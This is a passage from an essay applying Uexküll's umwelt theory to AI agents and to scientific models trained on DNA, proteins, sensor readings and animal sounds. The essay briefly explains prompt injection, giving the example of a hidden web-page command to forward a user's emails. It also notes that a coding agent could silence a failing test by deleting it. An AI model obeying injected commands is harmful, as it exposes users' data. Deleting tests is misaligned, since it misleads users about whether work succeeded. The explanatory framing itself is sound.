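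The model may also receive an accessibility tree. Operating systems and browsers produce this description of on-screen controls for assistive technologies, such as the screen readers that blind people use (*OS-Omni*, 2026). A Save button might appear in the tree as "button, Save, position (840, 610), size 80 × 30". In a screenshot, the same button is a small grey rectangle with four letters on it, and the model has to infer its function and position from the image.

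The agent's effectors include tool calls, keystrokes, mouse clicks and code that combines many steps. To press the Save button, an agent with the tree of interface elements may only need to name the button, while an agent with only a screenshot must give the coordinates of a point inside it, such as (880, 625).

Accessibility trees and screenshots each provide distinctions that the other lacks, so neither gives an agent a richer umwelt than the other. Full accessibility trees can run to millions of tokens, so Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, kept only the type, name, text, position and size of selected elements. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) describes a web agent whose developers cut the tree off at a fixed number of tokens, so a button near the end of a long page could be missing. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) found that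 a plain-text tree did not separate the controls in a pop-up dialog from those behind it, which the agent can't use until the dialog closes. A screenshot shows the dialog covering those controls, but it may not show whether a word is a link or ordinary text.

### A test, an edit and another test

Suppose a program contains a function that averages numbers, and a test checks that the average of 2 and 4 is 3. A coding agent runs the test and receives the message "expected 3, got 6". It opens the file and finds that the function divides the sum by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which here means dividing 6 by 1. It corrects the line and reruns the test, which now outputs "1 passed".

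Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, found that their coding agent spent much of its successful runs in such loops. From the fifth turn onwards, its two most frequent actions were editing a file and running code. The loop resembles the tick's at each stage:

| Stage | Tick | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| First cue | Smell of butyric acid | "Expected 3, got 6" |
| First act | Drops from the twig | Opens the file |
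| Second cue | Touch of hair | The line that divides by *n* − 1 |
| Second act | Runs about until it reaches bare skin | Corrects the line and reruns the test |
| Last cue | Warmth | "1 passed" |
| Last act | Bores in and drinks | Stops and reports to the user |
| If an act fails | Lands on something cold and climbs back up | Gets another failure message and edits again |

Uexküll's rule that an act extinguishes its cue holds here too. The error message and the faulty line come from the same program, so correcting the line removes the message. But the agent could also remove the message by deleting the test, much as a tick will drink any warm liquid through a membrane. Both acts respond to the cue, whether or not they achieve what the cue normally leads to.

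An agent's cues also last longer than a tick's. The model's input includes earlier results, so the error "expected 3, got 6" stays there after the program is fixed, and only the newest output shows the change. Yang and colleagues' software shortened all but the last five results to one line each, partly to keep outdated file contents out of the input.

A waiting tick's sense organs are always working, so butyric acid can make it drop at any moment. A model computes nothing between calls, and other software has to start each call. If a colleague edits a file after the agent has opened it, the agent will keep working from the old version until it reads the file again.

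A screen can change between an agent's screenshot and the action based on it. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average delay of 6.51 seconds, during which a dialog may appear and receive a click meant for the Save button. They added a small model that watches the screen continuously. It interrupts the main model's reasoning when a dialog appears, cancels a click if its target has gone, and prompts the main model to look again once a page has finished loading.

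On 100 desktop tasks, adding the watcher cut the time spent on everything except reasoning by 33 percent, with a success rate of 68.0 percent compared with 66.3 percent without it. On 49 web tasks with changing content, it raised success from 39.5 to 44.2 percent. The main model still receives snapshots, but their timing now depends partly on events on the screen.

People write many of an agent's cues. A programmer writes a test's error message to tell readers what went wrong, whereas mammals don't give off butyric acid to inform ticks. Without such a message, the agent may have no cue at all. Many Linux commands, for example, print nothing when they succeed. Yang and colleagues thought this silence could confuse a model, so their software adds a message saying that the command ran successfully and produced no output.

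The user's request reaches the model in the same stream as everything it observes. Xie and colleagues include the instruction in the observation in their formal definition of an agent's task. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in a web page, such as "forward the user's emails to this address", hoping the agent will obey it. This is called prompt injection. Developers label where each piece of text comes from and train models to give the user's words priority, but the model still has to distinguish instructions it should follow from text that is only part of its surroundings.

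### Changing the interface and keeping the model

Yang and colleagues tested how much an agent's performance depends on its interface. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 reported faults in open-source Python programs to fix. With an ordinary Linux command line, it fixed 11.0 percent. With commands designed for language models, it fixed 18.0 percent, although the model itself had not changed. The new commands searched for text, displayed 100 lines of a file at a time, and replaced chosen lines after checking the new code for errors. Yang and colleagues then altered one part of this interface at a time:

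| Interface | Faults fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0 |
| Displays 30 lines at a time | 14.3 |
| Displays the whole file | 12.7 |
| No editing command | 10.3 |
| Editing without the check for errors | 15.0 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0 |

One percentage point is only three faults, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. An agent that receives the whole file has access to every distinction the 100-line display offers and many more, yet it did worse. Ay and Löhr's definition would give this agent the larger umwelt, but the definition leaves out what a system does with its readings. The agent also did worse with search results shown one by one than with no search commands, because it tended to open every result, which could use up its budget, whereas people usually stop when they have seen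 enough.

Xie and colleagues compared ways for models to observe a desktop, using 369 tasks in programs such as spreadsheets, email and image editors. GPT-4o completed 11.36 percent of the tasks with the accessibility tree, 5.03 percent with screenshots and 11.21 percent with both. People who had not used the software before completed 72.36 percent. The tree lists the coordinates of each control, while a model with only a screenshot has to estimate them, which Xie and colleagues found models did badly. Some of GPT-4o's difficulty with screenshots therefore came from aiming clicks rather than recognising what was on the screen. The tree did not help Gemini 1.5 Pro, which completed about 5 percent of the tasks in all three conditions.

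Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark. In every condition, the agent could also run code and command-line tools:

| Other channels | Score (%) | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree and screen | 65.6 | 28.6 |
| Accessibility tree only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Screen only | 62.8 | 33.3 |

The agent needed more steps when either channel was removed, but removing the screen made no clear difference to its score. An agent with several channels can often use one to make up for the loss of another, for example by reading a spreadsheet's contents with code instead of looking at the cells.

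Models given the same channels also used them differently. Of the calls that used either the tree or the screen, GPT-5.4 made 80 percent through the tree, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94 percent through the screen. The two agents could have made the same distinctions but relied on different ones, so an agent's channels alone are not enough to determine its functional umwelt.

An agent that takes one screenshot per step and has no sound misses speech and anything that appears only between screenshots. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, built 100 browser tasks that depend on such information. Examples include following a spoken meeting and counting the reviews that contain the word "excellent" on a page that shows one review at a time and changes it every few seconds. They added images taken between steps, transcripts of speech, and the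 model's own notes on what it had just seen. With these additions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 38 to 82 percent, though two repeat runs gave 78 and 76 percent.

The additional senses account for only part of this gain. Li and Shi added the changes one after another and found that 19 of the 44 points came from the way they presented information the agent could already obtain, including a text list of the page's buttons and fields. The extra images added 1 point, the transcripts 6 and the notes 18. The images were worth about 10 points once the model was also taking notes. With Gemini 3 Flash, however, the extra images lowered the score by 12 points. An additional observation channel can therefore make an agent perform worse, even when it carries information the task requires.

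A model can also perceive what it needs and be unable to act on it. Li and Shi gave twelve of the tasks that depend on speech to OpenAI's voice model gpt-realtime-2, which received the sound directly along with screenshots. It completed two of them, and eleven when they also gave it the list of buttons and fields. It had evidently understood the speech well enough the first time but could not find where to click or type.

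### Current scores

By 2026, models no longer needed an accessibility tree to do well on short desktop tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent on a revised version of Xie and colleagues' benchmark, without the tree or code. Xie and colleagues had predicted that screenshots alone would work best in the long run, because not all software provides a good tree. But misplaced clicks are one way current agents still fail, according to Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which scores the intermediate stages of tasks.

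Agents do worse on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In its first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of them, compared with 83.5 percent of the short tasks. Scores have since risen. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7 percent of tasks completed, or 77.9 percent with partial credit, though Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 72.6 percent, at about 40 minutes per task, but that score also includes partial credit and covers only a subset of the tasks.

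Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* change while the agent is working. In one, the agent is filling in an expense claim when an email arrives that affects what it should claim. A person might notice an alert, but the agent has to decide to check the inbox again. The first agents tested often missed information that arrived partway through a task. Faster screenshots would not solve this, because an agent could see the expense form perfectly and still not open the email.

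### Screens built for people

Screens are an odd way for a language model to use a computer, because they were designed for people. A spreadsheet program stores the number 14 in a cell and draws it as pixels for a person to read. An agent that works from screenshots has to recover the number from those pixels. It then moves the pointer, which was designed for a human hand, by writing two coordinates as text. Wang and colleagues use the term "human-interaction prior" for the assumption, built into such interfaces, that the user works as a person does.

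Screens are also designed for human habits of attention. A person who notices movement can catch a message that fades after three seconds, but an agent may miss it if it appears and disappears between two screenshots. People can ignore an advertisement at the edge of a page, whereas every part of a model's input uses computation and, as Yang and colleagues point out, can distract the model.

Even so, the screen has a great advantage for an agent. Because people rely on it, developers usually make sure it shows what a user needs. They take less care with the accessibility tree, which may omit custom-drawn elements. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a value the agent had typed into a field did not appear in the tree. The agent took a screenshot to confirm that the value was there, then continued using the tree.

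*Tactile* (2026) likewise relies first on accessibility data and uses the screen where the data are inadequate. The data were meant for disabled people, but they suit agents because they name each control and list what it can do. Wang and colleagues' software also checks that a control still exists just before the agent uses it, and lists what changed afterwards. An agent can send several actions at once, with an instruction to wait between two of them until a box is ticked. Part of the functional circle then runs without the model, somewhat like an animal's reflex.

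Other researchers want to change the software itself. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues that web pages suit users and programming interfaces suit developers, but neither suits agents, so websites should offer a third kind of interface. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) regards the translation layers that agents now use as a temporary measure until developers design programs for machines to operate directly. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) cites tests in which agents that could use both web pages and programming interfaces did better than agents limited to pages.

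The designer of an interface for agents decides which distinctions reach them. A shopping site might give an agent each product's price and delivery date but leave out the photograph that would show a buyer that a chair is the wrong shade of green. The agent would make fewer mistakes reading the page but could still order the wrong chair. Its user might also find it harder to check the agent's work, since the two would see different descriptions of the same shop.

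### Does tool use close the functional circle?

Tool use supplies a loop, in the functional sense, that a chat model lacks. If a chat model wrongly writes that it has fixed a bug, only the user can correct it. An agent can run the test, and the result depends on the program rather than on what the agent wrote about it.

Tools also let an agent make new distinctions by acting, as Ay and Löhr's account would predict. Two versions of a program may look equally sound when read but behave differently when run. An agent that can only read them may be unable to distinguish them in practice, but an agent that can run them can find out which one works.

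An agent perceives the effect of its action only if it examines the result. If it clicks Save and moves on without looking, it can't tell whether the file was saved. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents often skipped final checks and spent less than 7 percent of their activity recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

Uexküll would still have called the agent an aid, with the user as its operator. That view was easier to defend for a search engine, because the user reads its results. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program may never see the message "expected 3, got 6", so it is hard to count that message as part of the user's umwelt. A defender of Uexküll could reply that a householder doesn't see a thermostat's readings either, and nobody concludes that the thermostat is a subject. This reply is fair if an umwelt has to be experienced, but it doesn't affect the functional claim, because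 it is still the agent that distinguishes a failed test from a passed one and acts on the difference. Emmeche's doubts about the robot Elmer would apply to a coding agent too.

Enactivists would still object that the agent has nothing at stake, since only the user loses anything if the program never works. Engineers can give an agent something that resembles a stake. Yang and colleagues, for example, limited their agent to four dollars' worth of computation per fault, after which the software submitted whatever the agent had done so far. Running out of money ended the attempt but did not change the model, which could then work on the next fault. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing would come closer to what enactivists require, since repeated failure would stop it from running. But its weights would remain on a disk, and anyone who paid for the computing could start it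 again, just as anyone could recharge Elmer's batteries.

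## Models trained on genomes, proteins and sensor readings

Some biologists now train models on DNA. The user of a coding agent can read the faulty line in a program, but finding a gene in DNA takes software and laboratory tests. Other models learn from protein sequences, smartwatch readings or telescope data. People collected all these data but didn't write them, so the models can't simply repeat what people have said.

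### DNA, one letter at a time

Evo 2 is a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built with several partners. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical base, written A, C, G and T. Each base is one token, so Evo 2 avoids the spelling problem that language models have when a token combines several letters.

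It is trained to predict the next base. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion bases from all the main branches of life. Training began with stretches of 8,192 bases, chosen mainly from in and around genes, and later used stretches of up to a million. In one test, it retrieved a string of 100 bases from among a million random ones.

Long stretches are useful because the meaning of a few bases can depend on distant ones. Cells translate genes in groups of three bases, called codons, and some codons mark the end of a protein. In most organisms these stop codons are TAA, TAG and TGA. Mycoplasma bacteria use only the first two, and some ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, use only TGA. Brixi and colleagues inserted stop codons too early in genes from all three groups. Evo 2's predictions distinguished the three codes, but the model needed 4,000 to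 8,000 bases of context to identify the ciliate code.

For safety, the developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus out of Evo 2's training data. Evo 2 can still receive the genome of a human virus, which has the same kinds of letters as any other genome. But it predicts such genomes poorly, and it does about as well as chance when prompted to complete a viral protein. Much of what matters in these genomes is therefore outside its functional umwelt.

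### Scoring mutations

Evo 2 can score a mutation without any training on disease. It gives a sequence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its bases, each predicted from the ones before it. The score is the difference a mutation makes:

score = ln *P*(mutated sequence) − ln *P*(original sequence)

Suppose a gene starts with ATG, the usual start codon, and the model gives these bases probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.648. If a mutation changes the T to a C, the probabilities might become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.4, with a product of 0.018. Counting only these three bases, the score is ln(0.018 / 0.648), or −3.58. A very negative score means the mutated sequence is unlike those that evolution has preserved.

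Brixi and colleagues used a model trained on DNA in which genes were not marked to score mutations around the starts of thousands of genes. Mutations in the start codon sharply lowered the probability the model assigned to the sequence. After the start codon, the effect of mutations followed a repeating three-base pattern. It was weakest at the third base of each codon, which can often change without changing the protein.

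The researchers also tested Evo 2 on ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants that experts have classified as harmful or harmless. Three other models did better on single-letter changes in the coding parts of genes, but Evo 2 did best on insertions and deletions, and on changes outside the coding parts. They then trained a classifier on Evo 2's embeddings to recognise mutations that disable BRCA1, a gene involved in breast cancer. Given two single-letter mutations, one that disables the gene and one that does not, the classifier would rank them correctly about 95 percent of the time.

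The training data included only one human genome, so Evo 2 can't have learned from differences between sick and healthy people. It relies instead on harmful changes seldom lasting in evolution. Its cue for harm is an improbable DNA letter, much as the tick's cue for a mammal is butyric acid. This cue should work less well for diseases of old age, which natural selection does less to remove. However, *Evo 2*, a March 2026 update from Arc Institute, describes a study in which the model's scores for variants of APOE, a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, reflected how much each variant contributes to risk.

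A person's nerve cells and liver cells contain almost the same DNA but use different genes, so a model that receives only DNA can't tell which kind of cell the DNA came from. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome 2, released in November 2026, receives a million bases and a description of a tissue, cell type or cell state. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues tested how well the model finds variants that change gene activity in particular kinds of cell. When 90 percent of its picks had to be right, it found twice as many as earlier models.

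### Features for genes and viruses

Brixi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Evo 2's layers to see what the model had learned. This second network represents the model's activity at each position as a combination of a few features from a long list. They looked for features that were more active in DNA with a known structure than in other DNA.

In people and many other organisms, the coding parts of a gene, called exons, alternate with introns, which the cell cuts out before it makes a protein. Evo 2 had separate features for coding regions, introns, the first base of an exon after an intron, and the last base of an exon before one. These features also identified exons and introns in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data, though the mammoth's close relation to living elephants makes this less surprising. Other features responded to DNA that codes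 for spiral or sheet-like parts of proteins, although the model had never received data on protein shapes.

One feature responded to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also responded to spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as part of their immune defences, even after the researchers scrambled the spacers' letters. The researchers conclude that the model associates spacers with viruses rather than having memorised particular viral sequences. But a scrambled spacer is no longer viral DNA, so the feature must be responding to the spacer's position. The model's category may have different boundaries from the one biologists call "virus".

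In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, features from Evo 2 were easier to interpret than its raw embeddings in 42 of 55 tests with known genomic concepts. A feature that matches a concept shows that the model registers a structure, but not that it uses it. Frameshifts are part of Evo 2's functional umwelt because there is evidence that it does both. A frameshift is an insertion or deletion that changes how the cell groups all the later bases into codons. One feature responded to frameshifts, and they lowered the probability the model gave to a sequence much more than harmless substitutions did.

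Evo models can also use a gene's neighbours as a clue to its function. Bacterial genes that work together often lie close together. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes prompting an earlier Evo model with the DNA around such genes so that it would generate a new gene with a related function.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, mostly of 20 kinds, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale introduced ESM3, a protein model whose largest version has 98 billion parameters. The model represents each position in the chain with a token for the amino acid, another for the local shape, and others for what that part of the protein does. During training, the developers hid some of these tokens and the model predicted them from the rest, so it can predict a shape from an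 amino acid sequence or suggest a sequence for a shape. Because shapes vary continuously, a separate network first replaces the arrangement around each amino acid with one of 4,096 codes, and the model loses differences too fine for the codes to record.

ESMC, a newer model in the same family, learned from sequences alone. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, trained it to predict amino acids in about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Its largest version has 6 billion parameters, according to Biohub's *ESMC 600M*. A second model, ESMFold2, turns ESMC's representations into three-dimensional structures. Using only these representations, ESMFold2 predicted how antibodies attach to their targets more successfully than AlphaFold 3, a leading structure model. ESMC must therefore have learned a good deal about shape from the sequences.

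Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, looked for features in an older model, ESM-2. In a single layer they found up to 2,548 features that corresponded closely to known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules. These features covered at most 143 concepts, so many shared a label. They also found features that responded consistently to something in proteins but matched no label in the database.

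The number of features depends partly on the researchers' choices. Biohub reports 16,384 features in ESMC, but it chose that number when it set up the sparse autoencoder, which could use 64 of them at each position. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* explains that a short list of features might have one for all metal-binding sites, while a longer list might have separate features for binding zinc, calcium, and iron-sulphur clusters. Neither list gives the correct count of the model's concepts.

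General language models have begun to learn from protein sequences too. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and tested whether they could predict the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could, but not when Tu shuffled the sequences. Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein model in the comparison. Both Claude models also succeeded on 56 proteins that became public only after the models were trained, so they weren't relying on memorised sequences.

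Other companies' models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, showed no sign of such training. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6 models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and laboratory tests found evidence that some of these proteins bind to their targets. A model may therefore be able to do useful work on proteins by drawing on what people have written about them, even if it is poor at continuing a raw sequence.

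### Readings from watches and telescopes

A smartwatch records heart rate, movement, skin temperature and other signals as continuously varying numbers. Google trained LSM-2 (2025) on 40 million hours of such readings from more than 60,000 people. A model of this kind divides each signal into short periods, each of which becomes a token, much as a vision transformer divides an image into patches. If a token covers ten minutes of one signal, a day of heart-rate readings gives 144 tokens. The numbers inside a token can stay continuous, like the colour values in an image patch.

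Recordings are full of gaps, because people take their watches off to charge them and some sensors switch off to save power. LSM-2 receives a special token wherever data is missing. If its developers had instead filled each gap by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side, the model would have been unable to tell estimates from measurements. During training, they hid additional readings behind the same token and had the model reconstruct them. The model was penalized only for errors on these hidden readings, because nobody knows the true values in a real gap.

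LSM-2 got worse at estimating who has high blood pressure when the researchers withheld night-time readings, which suggests it had learned to use them. Doctors also find these readings informative, so the model was probably not relying on a chance pattern in the data. But its input doesn't include the reason a reading is missing, so it can't distinguish a watch on a charger from a broken sensor unless the other signals differ.

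AION-1, an astronomy model that the research group Polymathic AI released in 2025, combines data from many instruments. It was trained on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five sky surveys. These include images, spectra (which show how much light an object gives off at each wavelength) and single numbers such as brightness. Separate tokenizers convert each kind of data into tokens from a fixed list. The model then predicts hidden tokens from the others, so it might predict part of a galaxy's spectrum from its image. Its versions have between 300 million and 3.1 billion parameters.

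Because its list of tokens is fixed, the tokenizer has to round measurements. If two stars have brightnesses of 15.32 and 15.34 and the tokenizer gives both the same token, the model can't distinguish them by brightness. This limit is stricter than the one text tokens impose, since a text token always stands for the same letters. Still, small networks trained on AION-1's embeddings could estimate properties of stars and classify galaxies by shape, so the tokens preserve much of what astronomers look for.

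### New concepts or familiar ones?

Most of the features that researchers have named match concepts biologists already had, partly because of how researchers search. Brixi and colleagues looked for features that responded to known structures, and that method can't find a concept nobody has. AI agents described ESMC's features by comparing them with existing databases, which also favours familiar concepts. The matches are still informative, because Evo 2 learned its exon features from regularities in DNA, without labels for exons.

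Features that match no single known biological pattern are harder to interpret. They may respond to a pattern nobody has described, a mixture of familiar patterns, or an artifact of which organisms people have sequenced. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) describes the hope that such features will reveal new biology as "studying the model to study the biology".

Some apparent discoveries are new examples of old concepts. Evo 2's prophage feature also responded to regions that a standard program had not marked as viral, and these contained genes typical of prophages. Biohub used ESMC's representations to arrange 6.8 billion protein sequences in an atlas, which shows evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes that existing databases did not contain. Biologists already had the concept of a gene-editing enzyme. To show that a model has a concept people lack,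 researchers would need to find a feature that matches no known category and predicts experimental results better than any combination of known categories does.

### Do scientific models agree with one another?

If capable models converge whatever their input, they should represent a molecule similarly even when they receive it in different forms. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 59 models. Some receive a molecule as a line of text, such as "CCO" for ethanol. Others receive the position of every atom in space. The researchers compared which molecules each model treats as similar, giving most weight to the most similar ones.

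Text models agreed with models of atomic positions more closely than any vision model has been reported to agree with a language model. Protein models that receive sequences agreed with those that receive structures nearly twice as closely as the best such pairs did for small molecules. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best model. Edamadaka and colleagues take these results as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

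The researchers' explanation for the first result also fits the opposing view, that models share concepts where their inputs overlap. The small molecules in the test were close to their most stable shapes, so the text contained most of the relevant information even without the atoms' positions, and both kinds of model received much the same information.

Training data also had a strong influence. Models with different designs trained on the same materials were more alike than models with the same design trained on different materials. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that its representation works only for a narrow range of molecules, because another model did much better on a more varied test. If they are right, this exception supports convergence among general models but not specialised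 ones.

Models can also have similar representations because they all miss the same information. When the researchers gave materials models large molecules unlike anything in their training data, nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. They all lacked the details that set these molecules apart. High similarity is therefore evidence that models represent reality accurately only if they also make good predictions.

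The materials data are also partly human-made, since many of the energies in them come from computer simulations that use physicists' approximations, so models may partly be converging on those approximations. Protein sequences avoid this problem because evolution produced them, although people chose which organisms to sequence. The close agreement among protein models is therefore some of the better evidence that different inputs can lead to similar concepts, at least when one input largely determines the other, as a protein's sequence largely determines its shape.

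### Can a system without effectors have an umwelt?

LSM-2 receives a person's heart rate but cannot change it, and its sensors belong to the watch. Uexküll would therefore have denied it an umwelt, as he did the oak. Under Ay and Löhr's definition, however, sensing is enough for an umwelt. LSM-2 also uses some of the distinctions it makes to estimate the person's blood pressure, so it has a functional umwelt but no functional circle.

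The model can become part of a feedback loop through the person wearing the watch. If an app uses the model's output to advise her to rest, and she does, her heart rate falls and the next readings show it. This can happen without any change to the model's weights or the kind of input it receives.

Laboratory tests could give DNA and protein models a more direct loop. Researchers have built many of these models' designs and tested them:

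| Design | Model | Result in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes of viruses that infect bacteria | Evo 2 | 16 of 285 worked |
| DNA that is more accessible in one type of human cell than in another | Evo 2 | 4 of 24 differed more than twofold |
| Small proteins that bind to a target | ESMFold2 | 36 to 88 percent bound, depending on the target |
| Proteins derived from antibodies | ESMFold2 | 15 to 29 percent bound, depending on the target |

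The tasks differ too much for these rates to be compared. But the viruses show that a laboratory test can reveal differences that reading the designs did not. All 285 designs seemed good enough to build, and only a test with living bacteria separated the 16 that worked from the rest. Similarly, a coding agent that runs a program can find problems it missed when reading the code.

In these experiments the results went to the researchers, so the model affected the world without perceiving the effect. The work on accessible DNA included a feedback loop, but it ran inside a computer. Evo 2 generated sequences, other models predicted which parts a cell would leave open, and a search program used the predictions to guide what Evo 2 generated next. The cue in this loop was another model's prediction about a cell. The researchers used this method to spell out "EVO2" in Morse code as a pattern of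 open regions. Collaborators put the DNA into mouse stem cells only later, and the open regions there largely matched the predictions.

Arc Institute plans to connect its models to laboratories in a repeating cycle of reading, thinking and writing. Whether this forms a functional circle depends on how the models use the results. If researchers retrain a model on the designs that worked, its next version will do better, but this is more like natural selection acting on ticks than one tick searching for bare skin. If the results instead enter the input of a model that then chooses the next experiment, the loop is a functional circle like a coding agent's, though each cycle may take weeks.

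### Dolphin sounds and a dolphin's world

DolphinGemma is a Google model with about 400 million parameters, trained on recordings of Atlantic spotted dolphins. A tokenizer called SoundStream converts their whistles and clicks into tokens, and the model predicts which sound comes next. It runs on phones that researchers from the Wild Dolphin Project take into the field. NatureLM-audio, from the Earth Species Project, covers many more animals and combines their sounds with text, so it can name a species or describe a call.

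Nicola Zengiaro, a philosopher of signs, argues in *For a semiotic of opacity* (2025) that such models cannot translate what animals communicate. In Zengiaro's view, a signal has meaning only within the animal's umwelt, where it is tied to a body, a situation and other animals. A model has no umwelt, on this view, so it can classify a whistle but not interpret it. Zengiaro also objects that these projects treat animal sounds as a language with words and grammar, when many may serve to change another animal's mood or behaviour instead of describing anything.

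Animal sounds can be hard to interpret without context. Male crickets sing at different speeds at different temperatures, and females take this into account. A model that receives only recordings may not be able to tell whether a slow song comes from a cold cricket or from another species. Adding a thermometer reading could solve that problem. Missing context is a reason to give a model more observation channels, and the Wild Dolphin Project already records which dolphin made a sound and what it was doing.

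Recording and tokenizing can also remove information that matters to a dolphin. Dolphins hear frequencies far above the human range, and equipment made for human hearing would discard those sounds before they reached a model. A model may also pick up differences that mean nothing to a dolphin, such as the noise of a particular boat. Predicting the next sound well therefore doesn't show that a model divides sounds up the way a dolphin does.

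Zengiaro takes a more useful test from the semioticians Kalevi Kull and Peeter Torop, who hold that a sign has been translated only if it sets off a functional circle in the receiver's umwelt. A system called CHAT comes close to passing. It plays artificial whistles that researchers have paired with objects, such as seaweed or a toy. When a dolphin imitates one, the researchers treat it as a request for the object. If the dolphin whistles to get the seaweed, the sign affects what both the dolphin and the person do. But people invented these whistles, so the system has given dolphins a new signal without translating any of their own.

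Researchers could test a model's grasp of natural sounds by playing dolphins pairs of whistles that differ only in a way the model registers. If the dolphins respond differently to the two whistles, and keep doing so with new recordings, the model has picked out a distinction that belongs to their functional umwelt. Even Zengiaro's critical *Translating the wild* allows that AI systems might support new kinds of contact between species if people stop treating the systems as transparent translators.

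Such a test would give the model and its users partial access to a dolphin's functional umwelt, revealing one cue at a time, as Uexküll's experiments did for the tick. It would not reveal what hearing a whistle is like for the dolphin.
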